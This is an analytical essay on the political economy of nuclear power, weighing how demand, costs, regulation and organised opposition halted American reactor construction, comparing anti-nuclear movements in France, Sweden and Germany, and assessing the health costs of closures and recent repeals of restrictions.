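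Cooper studied 251 reactors that American utilities had planned. He tested about two dozen factors that might explain whether a utility finished a reactor or cancelled it, including the reactor's size, the safety rules in force, interest rates and the growth of demand in its state. Utilities were less likely to finish a reactor when safety rules were stricter, and less likely after the accident. They were more likely to finish it where demand was growing faster. Interest rates were clearly linked to cost, but not to whether utilities finished a reactor.

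Cooper's results support a mixed explanation, although the analysis probably can't separate the causes as cleanly as the results suggest. Regulators added safety rules throughout the 1970s, so a count of the rules also captures the effects of anything else that steadily worsened for the industry. The years after the Three Mile Island accident also brought a deep recession and a large surplus of generating capacity. The accident was probably the deciding factor for some of the 42 half-built reactors that utilities abandoned, but it is much less likely to have prevented 200 new ones.

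### How could opponents win without a vote?

Opponents almost never persuaded regulators to refuse a plant, but a utility could win every hearing and still lose a lot of money.

Opponents could cost a utility money by delaying its plant. In Montgomery and Quirk's figures, contested applications for a construction permit took about five months longer than uncontested ones among those filed in 1966, and more than twelve months longer among those filed in 1970. But there was almost no difference for 1967, and opponents did not always cause the longer reviews, because the AEC's own staff and advisers often raised the same questions. Once a utility had its permit, construction continued during an appeal unless someone with the authority to halt it did so, which was rare. One exception was the Bailly plant, near the Indiana Dunes, where opponents repeatedly got the courts to stop work.

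Opponents had far more effect when they changed the licensing procedure for all reactors, as they did at Calvert Cliffs. Montgomery and Quirk describe a 1974 study, led by Irvin Bupp at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which concluded that opponents used licensing to raise the price of a reactor to what they saw as its true cost to society. Economists often recommend a tax for this purpose, which would also have raised revenue. Montgomery and Quirk thought Bupp overstated the opponents' effect before 1970.

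Public opposition could also affect construction through state utility commissions. A utility that can charge customers for a plant during construction has less to borrow, so a delay costs it less. Linda Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth compared American and Japanese rules on this practice in 1995, according to student notes in Wikisum's *The political economy of nuclear power*. Japanese regulators allowed it, while many American states restricted or banned it. State commissions had also opened their proceedings to consumer and environmental groups, and became less friendly to utilities as a result.

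In the 1980s, opponents of nuclear power welcomed utility commissions' refusals to let utilities recover from customers what they had spent on reactors. Many customers who had no objection to reactors also supported the refusals, because they did not want to pay for a badly managed one.

Cohen and her co-authors trace the difference between Japan and the United States to the number of officials who could block a project. Japan's ruling party could promise a utility at the start that it would not withdraw its support when the plant was nearly finished. No American official could make that promise on behalf of all the agencies, courts and commissions, and the Shoreham plant was completed but never operated commercially. However, demand for electricity also grew rapidly in Japan while it slowed in the United States, and a comparison of only two countries can't show how much of the difference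 was due to politics.

Opponents could also raise a utility's costs by making investors nervous. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8 per cent a year on a ten-year loan, with everything repaid at the end. If it sees one chance in ten of losing the whole sum, it has to charge about 9.1 per cent to earn the same amount on average. If it sees three chances in ten, it has to charge about 11.9 per cent. Stopping a few plants would therefore have raised the interest rate for all the others, but only a little. Investors had other reasons to worry, including cost overruns and weak demand.

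Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner quoted by Koomey and Hultman, argues that a 1978 law ended nuclear construction by creating competitive power markets, in which investors rather than customers had to bear the risk of cost overruns and cancellations. The law came too late to explain the collapse in orders, but it helps explain why orders did not recover. Companies other than utilities generated 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 and almost 400 billion in 1995, so a utility that needed more power could buy it instead of building a plant.

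The best evidence that local politics raised costs comes from a comparison with coal. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. If these states were just expensive places to build, coal plants should have cost more there too. Many leading environmentalists in the 1970s preferred coal to nuclear power, so we would expect this pattern if local opposition raised costs. But it is a correlation, and a state's politics could have affected costs through its utility commission as well as through protesters.

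### Did protest itself change policy?

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, counted American protests against nuclear power each year from 1975 to 1995 and tested whether policy changed after them. He compared three ways protest might work. Protesters might change policy directly. They might first win over politicians or the public, who then change policy. Or protest might work only when the movement also has allies in government or public support.

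He found that protest had little or no effect on policy, and that any effect depended on allies and public opinion. He found similar results for the environmental and peace movements.

This is good evidence that crowds at Seabrook did not stop the industry, but much weaker evidence about the opposition as a whole. Protests peaked in 1979, after utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Giugni notes that protests then declined partly because the industry had nearly collapsed, leaving few targets. In the early 1970s, when lawyers and scientists were forcing changes in licensing, the movement held few protests, and most of that period falls outside his data. His study also has only about twenty yearly observations, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

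Kolb gives the movement more credit in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*. He compared the nuclear capacity that 18 rich democracies had planned with what they built before Chernobyl, and concluded that opponents caused some of the reductions by disrupting construction, going to court or changing what voters wanted. Like Giugni, he found that success depended on public opinion and on divisions among the powerful. He studied when opponents succeeded across countries with very different political institutions, so his results do not contradict a weak effect in the United States.

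### Did Chernobyl stop construction?

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident in 34 countries that had built nuclear plants. In the simplest comparison, growth fell by about 0.7 reactors a year per country in the 15 democracies and did not change in the other 19 countries. When the comparison allows for each country's existing trend, growth fell by about 1.0 reactors a year per country in the democracies and 0.3 in the others.

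They think fossil-fuel companies exploited the public's fear. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from these companies were less likely to vote for nuclear power, especially in close votes. That had not been true before the accident. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising began to print more articles against nuclear power, and British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against it more often. The donations may not have changed any votes, since companies could have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. But the pattern suggests that nuclear power's competitors contributed to some of what looked like public opposition.

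Chernobyl cannot explain the American halt. By 1973, utilities had already ordered the reactors that would open in 1985. Once the reactors ordered by then were finished, the number in operation would have stopped growing with or without Chernobyl. This also weakens the international result, because the United States had 90 of the 294 reactors in the democracies studied. An earlier summary, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributes the fall to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could have an effect sooner than a lack of orders, but the effect would still be small in a country with few reactors left to finish.

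### How much weight does each cause bear?

Slower growth in electricity demand probably accounts for about half of the halt in American reactor construction. Its timing matches the halt, and it was large enough to make most of the planned capacity unnecessary. Rising reactor costs probably account for another 40 per cent, since utilities kept building fossil-fuel plants while they cancelled reactors. High interest rates, the new electricity markets and direct blocking of plants by opponents account for the remaining tenth.

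If regulation caused about half of the rise in costs, it accounts for about 20 per cent of the halt. Opponents caused some of that regulation, and engineers' discoveries and the accident at Three Mile Island caused the rest. If opponents caused between a third and two-thirds of the regulation, they account for roughly 7 to 13 per cent of the halt through it. Adding a few percentage points for blocked plants, nervous investors and hostile commissions brings organised opposition's share of the halt to about 10 to 20 per cent.

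These percentages are rough guesses, and the causes made one another worse. A utility with fast-growing demand could have afforded an expensive reactor, and one with cheap reactors could have used them to replace old coal plants.

The studies disagree partly because they address different questions. Montgomery and Quirk give opponents a large role because they were explaining why costs rose after 1970. Giugni gives them a small role because he studied street protests, most of which took place after reactor orders had collapsed. Poberejsky and Gex attribute nearly everything to the accident because they compare America with countries that kept building reactors. The sharpest disagreement that remains is over the accident, which Koomey and Hultman think mattered less than the other causes combined. The record of reactor orders favours their view.

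The opposition may have mattered more after orders stopped. Without it, utilities would still have stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s, but they would probably have finished some of the plants they abandoned. They would also have found it easier to order reactors again once the surplus of generating capacity was gone. By then, California and several other states had laws restricting new reactors.

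## Why did similar movements get different results in different countries?

Opponents of nuclear power in the United States, France, Sweden and Germany shared many fears and tactics, so the institutions and parties they faced probably explain much of the difference in results. The United States stopped ordering reactors without a national decision to do so. France kept building them during some of the largest protests in Europe. Sweden voted in 1980 to give up nuclear power but later reversed that decision, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

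### Kitschelt's scheme

Herbert Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the four movements by looking at how easily newcomers to each political system could get their demands heard and how well each government could carry out a policy once it had chosen one.

*Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) gives criteria for judging how open a political system is and how strong its government's capacity to act is. A system is open if many parties and groups voice demands, the legislature is independent of the government, interest groups compete instead of bargaining through a few official bodies, and new demands can win majority support. A government has a strong capacity to act if its administration is centralised, it has a good deal of control over the economy, and the courts have little independence from it.

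| Country | Access | Capacity | Expected tactics | Expected gain in access | Expected policy change | Pressure to change the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Work within the system | Much | Much | Little |
| United States | Open | Weak | Work within the system | Much | Little | Little |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Little | Little | Much |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation | Little | Little | Much |

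Opponents who can get a hearing have reason to lobby and testify, while those who can't are more likely to occupy a building site or found a new party. A strong government can change the country's policy if it changes its mind, but a weak one may be unable to carry out either its own programme or its opponents'.

The scheme predicts little policy change in both France and the United States, although France built its reactors and American utilities cancelled many of theirs. *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* (Kriesi 1995) addresses this by distinguishing the power to introduce a policy from the power to stop one. Challengers in a weak state can often block a policy but seldom get the alternative they want.

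Construction delays fit this version of the explanation well. By 1984, the reactors Kitschelt followed were on average 86 months late in the United States and 56 in West Germany, compared with 26 in Sweden and 16 in France. However, American utilities chose some of the delay in their country.

The labels "open" and "closed" are less certain than the delays. Kriesi considers Germany fairly open because of its federal system and strong courts. Kolb, who scored 18 countries on features such as federalism, referendums and judicial review, also puts Germany among the most open, and Sweden among the relatively closed. Kolb's scores therefore reverse the labels for two of the four countries. The disagreement is partly about what openness means. Swedish governments regularly consulted critics, but the constitution gave those critics few ways to stop a decision.

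### Courts, streets and parliaments

Kitschelt treated going to court as a way of working within the system, so his scheme predicts more of it in Sweden and the United States than in France and West Germany. But *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (Boyle 1998) found that opponents sued often in the United States, West Germany and France, and far less in Sweden.

Her explanation combines how centralised a country is with how sharply its government is separated from private groups. Swedish politics was centralised, and interest groups helped make policy, so critics had less reason to sue. French and German opponents brought nearly all their suits against the state because they saw it as responsible for the nuclear programme. American opponents sued a much wider range of targets.

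The mistake about French lawsuits badly damages Kitschelt's prediction about tactics, which the Americans who occupied Seabrook don't fit either. Hilson's *Critiquing Kitschelt* argues that the mistake invalidates Kitschelt's whole framework, but the prediction about results survives better because the French suits achieved almost nothing.

France had no atomic energy law, only regulations and decrees, according to Kolb. Judges could check whether officials had followed the licensing procedure, but had little basis for judging whether a reactor was safe. Between 1975 and 1981 opponents challenged more than fourteen planned plants. They lost nearly every case, and an appeal court overturned one of their victories within months.

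German judges had much more legal basis for stopping nuclear plants. The country's highest administrative court ruled in 1972 that safety came before the promotion of nuclear power. In 1976 parliament required every precaution that science and technology allowed, but left judges to decide what that meant. In 1977 courts suspended construction at four plants. At Brokdorf, near Hamburg, the judges questioned whether immediate construction was in the public interest, pointing out that politicians themselves disagreed. Courts had rejected suits against plants when the political parties still agreed on nuclear power.

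The suspensions were mostly temporary. Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran briefly, was the only German plant that closed because of a lawsuit. But officials began writing permits that could survive any conceivable challenge, which took years. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that court-ordered delays and changed safety requirements had raised the price of German nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. The estimate does not separate the two effects.

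Boyle concludes that West Germany was the only one of the four countries where lawsuits became critical in changing national policy. American opponents won the Calvert Cliffs case, but that ruling changed how the government reviewed reactors, while the German cases helped to reopen the question of whether the country should build them.

### France

About 15,000 people rallied against a planned French plant in 1971, four years before the occupation of Wyhl. After the oil shock of 1973, the French government greatly enlarged its reactor programme. Grossman's *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power Policies in Europe* compares how France, Sweden and West Germany responded to the oil shock, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He finds that the oil shock affected all three countries but had an especially strong effect on France, where the slogan was "No oil, no gas, no coal,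 no choice".

In July 1976, some 20,000 people demonstrated at Creys-Malville, in south-eastern France, against a large fast breeder reactor called Superphénix. Between 40,000 and 60,000 came the following July. That march turned into a battle with the police, and a protester died. The movement never fully recovered, according to Kolb, and the government did not change its plans at all in the next few years.

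In France, no large party needed the opponents of nuclear power. The Socialists were the most sympathetic, but they disagreed among themselves about reactors and found it easier to argue about who would own the industry and profit from it. This made nuclear power an ordinary dispute between left and right, in which both sides could support building reactors. When the Socialist François Mitterrand became president in 1981, he cancelled a fiercely opposed plant at Plogoff in Brittany but left the rest of the programme almost intact. His government allowed local referendums on new plants, but regional politicians could overrule them. Kitschelt writes that the government and the electricity company also threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship.

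That company, Électricité de France, belonged to the state, which could guarantee its debts. Opponents therefore had little chance of frightening its lenders, though they might frighten those of a private American utility. Kitschelt argues against another explanation, that France protected its nuclear industry because it had no strong oil companies to rely on. Sweden and West Germany also had weak energy industries, he writes, and both retreated from nuclear power.

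French opponents did better once a governing party wanted their votes. In 1997 the Greens joined a Socialist-led coalition, which closed the Superphénix reactor. Before the 2012 election, the Socialists made a pact with the Greens, and the Socialist candidate, François Hollande, promised to close Fessenheim, the country's oldest working plant. It closed in 2020, under his successor. Parliament also voted in 2015 to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from about three-quarters to half by 2025, but it later postponed the target and dropped it in 2023.

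### Sweden

Swedish opponents had a political party on their side much earlier. The Centre Party, which had its roots among farmers, turned against nuclear power in 1973, and its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976. His coalition partners wanted more reactors, and in 1977 the parties compromised on a law that barred utilities from fuelling a new reactor without either a contract to reprocess the used fuel or a plan to dispose of it with complete safety.

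Sweden's law resembled the one California had passed a year earlier, but Swedish utilities could satisfy it through their own work. To comply, they set up a joint research project, which designed a way to bury the waste deep in bedrock, and they eventually got permission to load their reactors. The dispute over whether they had done enough brought down Fälldin's government in October 1978.

Sweden's Social Democrats, then the largest opposition party, supported nuclear power and had resisted calls for a referendum. They agreed to one within about a week of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In *External shocks and policy change* (2005), the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt attributes this decision largely to electoral strategy. Nuclear power divided the party's supporters, and a referendum the following year would keep the issue out of the campaign for that September's election.

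Grossman instead emphasises Swedish culture, arguing that an egalitarian society disliked letting experts decide which dangers were acceptable. That may have strengthened opposition, but the same society had started building reactors with little argument, and it went on to finish several more. Nohrstedt's explanation accounts better for why the Social Democrats changed position when they did.

In Sweden's referendum of March 1980, all three options promised to give up nuclear power eventually. The Social Democrats' option won 39.1 per cent and the conservatives' similar one 18.9 per cent, and both let utilities complete a programme of twelve reactors. The option backed by the Centre Party, which would have closed the six working reactors within ten years, won 38.7 per cent. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for ending nuclear power. The number of working reactors doubled to twelve by 1985.

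After Chernobyl, Sweden's parliament scheduled the first two reactor closures for 1995 and 1996, but abandoned those dates in 1991 because industry and trade unions feared more expensive electricity. Sweden closed one reactor in 1999 and another in 2005, both at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. In 2010 parliament allowed utilities to replace old reactors with new ones. Owners closed four more over the next decade, mainly because they were losing money. The government that took office in 2022 set out to build new reactors.

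When Kitschelt was writing, Sweden seemed a good example of an open and strong system because opponents had won a national phase-out without much conflict. But a parliament that can easily change policy can also abandon a phase-out. The thirty-year deadline let the politicians of 1980 promise closures that others would have to carry out.

### Germany

Chernobyl is a fairly clean test of how one shock affects different countries. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) counted anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1975 to 1989, using reports from one national newspaper in each country. Average radiation doses differed between countries, but there were hot spots all over Europe, and in the first weeks nobody could say which regions would be worst affected. Official responses differed even between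 the two ends of a bridge over the Rhine, where German officials forbade children to play on the grass on their side and French officials declared the lettuces on theirs harmless.

Only West Germany had a large increase in the number of protests. Swiss opponents held a few big demonstrations, the number of French protesters did not rise significantly, and the Dutch movement stayed quiet. Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference to what was already happening in each country. German opponents were already campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 of them had demonstrated less than a month earlier. The Dutch government faced an election and quickly postponed its decision on two new plants, leaving opponents little to protest against.

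Grossman describes a nearly complete reversal of German public opinion after Chernobyl, and thinks Germany's federal system helped keep nuclear power a political issue because small parties could raise it in state parliaments. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that opponents found it easier to persuade the public where they had already blocked or slowed reactors. If so, public hostility was partly a result of the movements' success, and a simple comparison between countries will overstate how much it contributed to that success.

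West Germany's parties had begun to change before the Chernobyl accident. Activists from the anti-nuclear and other protest movements founded the Greens as a national party in 1980. German elections are largely proportional, and in 1983 the Greens entered the federal parliament with 5.6 per cent of the vote. Few parties that size win seats in France, where candidates usually have to finish first in a single district. The Greens competed with the Social Democrats for younger voters, and in 1986 the Social Democrats called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. West Germany closely fits the scheme's prediction that closed systems push opponents to found new parties.

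The two parties formed a federal government in 1998. They negotiated with the utilities before legislating. Their 2002 law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Owners could transfer part of an old plant's allowance to a newer one. In 2010, a coalition of conservatives and liberals under Angela Merkel kept the ban on new plants but extended the lives of existing ones by an average of twelve years.

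Then on 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest German reactors to close for three months. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for nearly six decades, and the state got Germany's first Green premier. By the summer the federal parliament had voted by a large majority to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies, the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

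German engineers had learned little about their own reactors that justified closing all of them. An official panel of reactor experts found the plants better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. Merkel also appointed an ethics commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Closing the oldest plants first was partly related to risk, but the government set closing dates for the rest regardless of how safe they were. The restriction was blunt, although a majority had considered versions of it for more than ten years.

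*Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a study of Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power, argues that the 2002 phase-out and years of support for renewable energy made it possible, and that neither the movement nor the Green party in France or Britain was strong enough to do the same. Honda makes a related criticism of Kitschelt, that fixed institutions can't explain changes over time. Germany had much the same constitution in 2002, 2010 and 2011, but which parties governed and what they feared from voters changed.

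### What decides the form of the outcome?

Kolb's comparison of 18 countries before Chernobyl is the broadest test of these explanations. The openness of a country's institutions made no clear difference across all 18, but it did once he left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had planned reactors but never built any. Conflict among political leaders, measured mainly by disagreement between and within parties, was the strongest factor with or without those four countries. The size of the movement did not matter on its own. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* similarly argues that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to change policy.

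These correlations come from a small number of countries, and a movement may itself have caused the parties to disagree. Still, the correlations fit the countries' individual histories. When opponents can block projects through independent courts or state governments, they mainly delay or cancel single plants. Opponents in the United States had many such opportunities but never a federal government committed to closing reactors, and they got laws in some states but no national phase-out. Nationwide restrictions came when parties took up the cause, as in Germany and Sweden, or competed over it, as in Austria.

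A political party can also bargain over the terms of nuclear policy, which courts and protesters can't easily do. Germany's 2002 law and Sweden's 1977 waste law both came from coalitions that had to satisfy supporters of nuclear power. Both laws were more carefully designed than Germany's 2011 decision, when hardly any large party still argued for keeping the plants open.

The evidence on ownership is weaker. Kolb notes that earlier comparative research found no effect on how opponents fared from state involvement in the industry, and Sweden's government voted for a phase-out while owning much of the industry. Ownership seems to matter more for the terms on which plants close. Germany's utilities negotiated to keep producing power for years longer, and the private owner of Barsebäck received a share in a state-owned plant as part of its compensation.

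How much a country had already built probably mattered more than who owned it. The movements in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway were only moderate in size, but all four countries kept nuclear power out. France had one of the strongest movements in Europe, but it also had reactors under construction, a workforce and a state company with debts to repay. When the Danish parliament removed nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985, it had no plants to close or owners to compensate.

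## Did the restrictions protect people, what did they cost, and can they be undone?

American reactors became much safer after the public opposition to nuclear power, and there is some evidence that closer regulation helped. But utilities that closed reactors, or decided not to finish them, mostly burned more coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. Several governments have since repealed their restrictions, but getting the reactors back has proved harder.

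### Fewer incidents

Benson tested whether reactors that waited longer for an operating licence were safer. Since 1984 the NRC has required every plant to report the same kinds of mishap, such as an unplanned shutdown, a failed safety system or a breach of operating limits. Benson counted these reports month by month for 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020 and compared the counts with how long each reactor's licence had taken.

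Benson found that reactors that waited 1 per cent longer for a licence had about 0.4 per cent fewer incident reports. The average wait rose from 21 months for reactors licensed before the Calvert Cliffs ruling to 82 months for those that applied after it. He estimated that a difference of this size is associated with 42 per cent fewer incidents. He controlled for each reactor's size and age, its builders' experience and its state's politics, and the result held when he changed these controls.

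Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement. Utilities short of money often let reviews drag on, so a long review did not always mean close scrutiny. Most of the incidents were minor, and a plant with fewer of them is not necessarily less likely to have a meltdown.

Benson found no safety benefit where state governments had intervened most, although reviews there were about 9 per cent longer. Reactors whose construction permits had taken longer were no safer either. However, he compared reactors of similar age, so his method can't detect the benefit of a rule that made all of them safer at once, such as the 1973 emergency cooling criteria, which were probably the best technical result of the public fight.

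Reportable incidents at a typical reactor fell from about five a month in the mid-1980s to about one every three months from 2001 on, a more striking change than the differences between plants. Newer reactors did no better than older ones, and the improvement came within existing plants, which suggests better operation rather than better design. The rules that followed Three Mile Island, INPO's inspections and operators' growing experience may all have contributed.

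Commercial incentives may also have improved safety. Reactors that passed from regulated utilities to companies competing in electricity markets had about a sixth fewer incidents. American reactors ran at about 60 per cent of capacity until 1985 and 90 per cent by 2000, according to Poberejsky and Gex. Preventing breakdowns makes a plant safer and gives its operator more electricity to sell, so operators did not have to give up output to improve safety.

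### Coal in the Tennessee Valley

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, shut down its five working reactors. Three were at Browns Ferry, site of the candle fire ten years earlier, and two were at Sequoyah in Tennessee. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) found that TVA's coal plants replaced roughly all the lost electricity. The Paradise plant in Kentucky supplied about a quarter of it.

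Severnini then studied nearly 56,000 births in counties with TVA coal plants, over the eighteen months before and after the shutdown. He estimated what would have happened without the shutdown from counties where the coal plant's output had barely changed. Babies born near Paradise after the shutdown weighed 134 grams less than he estimated they otherwise would have (the usual average was about 3,270 grams). Shorter pregnancies accounted for about a third of the difference.

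Severnini found no significant effect on birth weight near the other coal plants, even at Cumberland, where dust in the air rose by about as much as at Paradise but from a lower level. He infers that dust harms unborn babies only above a certain concentration. But the birth-weight result depends on a single county, and anything else that changed there in 1985 could have contributed. The effect is also at least twice as large as expected from earlier research on air pollution. Severnini called its size "really, really surprising" in Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*. The evidence that coal replaced nuclear power is much stronger, although a drought that cut TVA's hydroelectric output also increased its need for coal.

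TVA had good reason to close these reactors for repairs. NRC inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and a contractor had warned TVA that operators could not safely shut down the Sequoyah reactors in an accident. Severnini's comparison assumes that the reactors would otherwise have kept running without an accident. But even this targeted restriction increased air pollution, because coal was the only replacement available.

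### Germany after 2011

Germany provides a better test because it closed reactors for political reasons, not because inspectors had found them faulty. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors Germany closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a model on hourly records to predict how much electricity each power plant would produce, given demand, fuel prices and other conditions. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures, keeping demand and the growth of wind and solar power the same in both cases.

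The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours (53 billion kilowatt-hours) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced a little over half of this and imports about a fifth, while gas and brown coal supplied most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, most of it the value they assigned to these deaths.

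That figure was probably too high. It relied on power plants' reported emissions, which implied deaths valued at $8.7 billion a year, while readings from air monitors near the plants implied only $4.3 billion. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

The study also assumes that Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms without the closures. That is reasonable for the 2011 decision, since owners of these farms already received a guaranteed price. But the anti-nuclear movement had helped bring about that support for renewable energy, so a full account of the movement should credit it with some of the growth in wind and solar power. That does little to defend the closures themselves, because Germany could have used the new power to shut coal plants first.

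In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the closures. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people find accidents easier to picture than air pollution, whose victims nobody can trace to a particular power plant.

Closing reactors can also harm people by making electricity more expensive. Jarvis and colleagues cite a study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, who found that higher prices after Japan's post-Fukushima shutdowns led people to use less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather.

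### Lives saved by nuclear power

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. The paper assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have produced all of the electricity, about 95 per cent from coal and the rest from gas, and multiplied each amount by the average number of deaths that fuel causes per unit of electricity. The last column below applies these rates to a 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90 per cent of the time.

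| Fuel | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths a year from one large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 | 226 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 | 0.6 |

Kharecha and Hansen estimate that their death rates for coal and gas could be about four times too high or too low. The choice of replacement fuel matters even more, because the number of prevented deaths would be about nine-tenths lower if gas had replaced all the nuclear power. Their assumption about coal is plausible for the 1970s and 1980s, when coal was the usual alternative for a large power plant, but less so for later decades.

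The 1.84 million figure counts the deaths that nuclear power prevented, not the deaths that resulted from opposition to it. To estimate the latter, we need to know how many more reactors utilities would have built without opposition. Suppose opponents were responsible for ten of the reactors that American utilities cancelled, which would fit their modest share of responsibility for the halt. Ten large reactors might have produced 70 terawatt-hours a year. Over thirty years, they would have prevented about 60,000 deaths if they had replaced coal, or about 6,000 if they had replaced gas.

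Poberejsky and Gex give a far higher number, 2.3 million American deaths that could have been avoided if the Three Mile Island accident had not happened. They assume that the country would have built 200 more reactors, and also that reactors would have become about three times as powerful, until nuclear plants supplied 94 per cent of its electricity. Their number is closer to the highest imaginable figure than to an estimate.

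### The opponents' reply

Opponents of nuclear power can object that average death rates are a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the Fukushima accident will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. But they value the accidents and waste that Germany avoided at only about $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion if the risk is ten times the usual estimates.

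A rough check supports their conclusion, though by a smaller margin. Suppose an accident in Germany would cost about €670 billion, the highest estimate for Fukushima. The closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so they would be worth it only if the ten reactors would otherwise have had such an accident once every 80 to 220 years. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for a combined 20,000 years or so and have had two disasters on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one every 1,000 years. The closures therefore cost about four to twelve times the expected cost of the accidents they prevented.

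However, two disasters are too few for a reliable estimate of the risk. Much of Fukushima's fallout also blew out to sea, while an accident in the middle of Germany could contaminate far more inhabited land. If such an accident cost five times as much as Fukushima, the closures would just about pay for themselves at the lowest estimate of their cost. Some people may care more about preventing a disaster that empties a whole region than about preventing the same number of scattered deaths. That preference is reasonable, but it should count less for reactors that an expert panel had found better protected than Fukushima.

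Any harm from waste is harder to value because it may be centuries away. Economists usually discount future costs. At 3 per cent a year, $1 billion of damage in 300 years counts as about $140,000 today. Anyone who thinks it wrong to leave dangers to later generations will reject that calculation. But closing a reactor early prevents only the waste it would have gone on to produce.

Kharecha and Hansen left nuclear weapons out of their count because the uncertainty was too great, though a nuclear war could kill more people than all the air pollution in these studies. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, and reprocessing separates plutonium usable in bombs. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

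This is a strong argument for controlling enrichment, reprocessing and exports, but a weak one for closing ordinary power reactors in Germany, which had given up nuclear weapons by treaty and accepted international inspections. President Carter's 1977 decision to stop commercial reprocessing in the United States addressed the danger more directly and let power plants keep running.

### Repealed bans

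Wisconsin repealed its restriction on new reactors in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors in 2023 and large ones in a law signed in January 2026. These restrictions had lasted between 26 and 43 years, and none of the five states has gained a new nuclear plant since. California has kept its 1976 halt on new reactors, but in 2022 its legislature voted to let the Diablo Canyon plant run for about five more years than planned.

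Belgium passed a law in 2003 that banned new reactors and limited existing ones to forty years of operation. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government agreed with the owner, Engie, to keep the two newest reactors running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed both the phase-out and the ban on new plants, by 102 votes to 8. The repeal allowed owners to keep reactors open but did not require them to, and two more closed before the end of that year.

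South Korea abandoned its planned phase-out in 2022, and Japan has restarted more than a dozen of the reactors it shut after Fukushima. Reversal has been harder in Italy, where the government tried to return to nuclear power before 2011, but 94 per cent of those who voted in a referendum three months after Fukushima opposed the plan. In 2025 a later government approved a draft law to allow new reactors.

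### The overhaul of American regulation

The US Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the licensing of new reactors, with only two senators voting against it. The Act lowered some licensing fees and told the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Most of the older system remained. For example, Pielke notes that companies still have to pay most of the cost of their own regulation.

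President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025, when he ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in eighteen, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order also limited the review of a new reactor to eighteen months, told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation are harmful, and called for tighter limits on design changes during construction. Such changes had been among the most expensive parts of the regulatory ratchet. Pielke points out that a later president could undo these limits, since Congress has not put them into law.

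The NRC has already changed a good deal. In March 2026 it completed a new licensing framework for any type of reactor, so companies with unusual designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled plants. Congress asked for the framework in 2019, and the NRC finished it almost two years early. Another rule gives some regulations an expiry date. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) describes this rule as an early step, partly aimed at regulations that duplicate others.

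The NRC has also loosened a 1957 requirement to hold a public hearing on new reactors even when nobody objects. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) gives both the ADVANCE Act and the president's order as reasons. Opponents can still ask for a hearing of their own.

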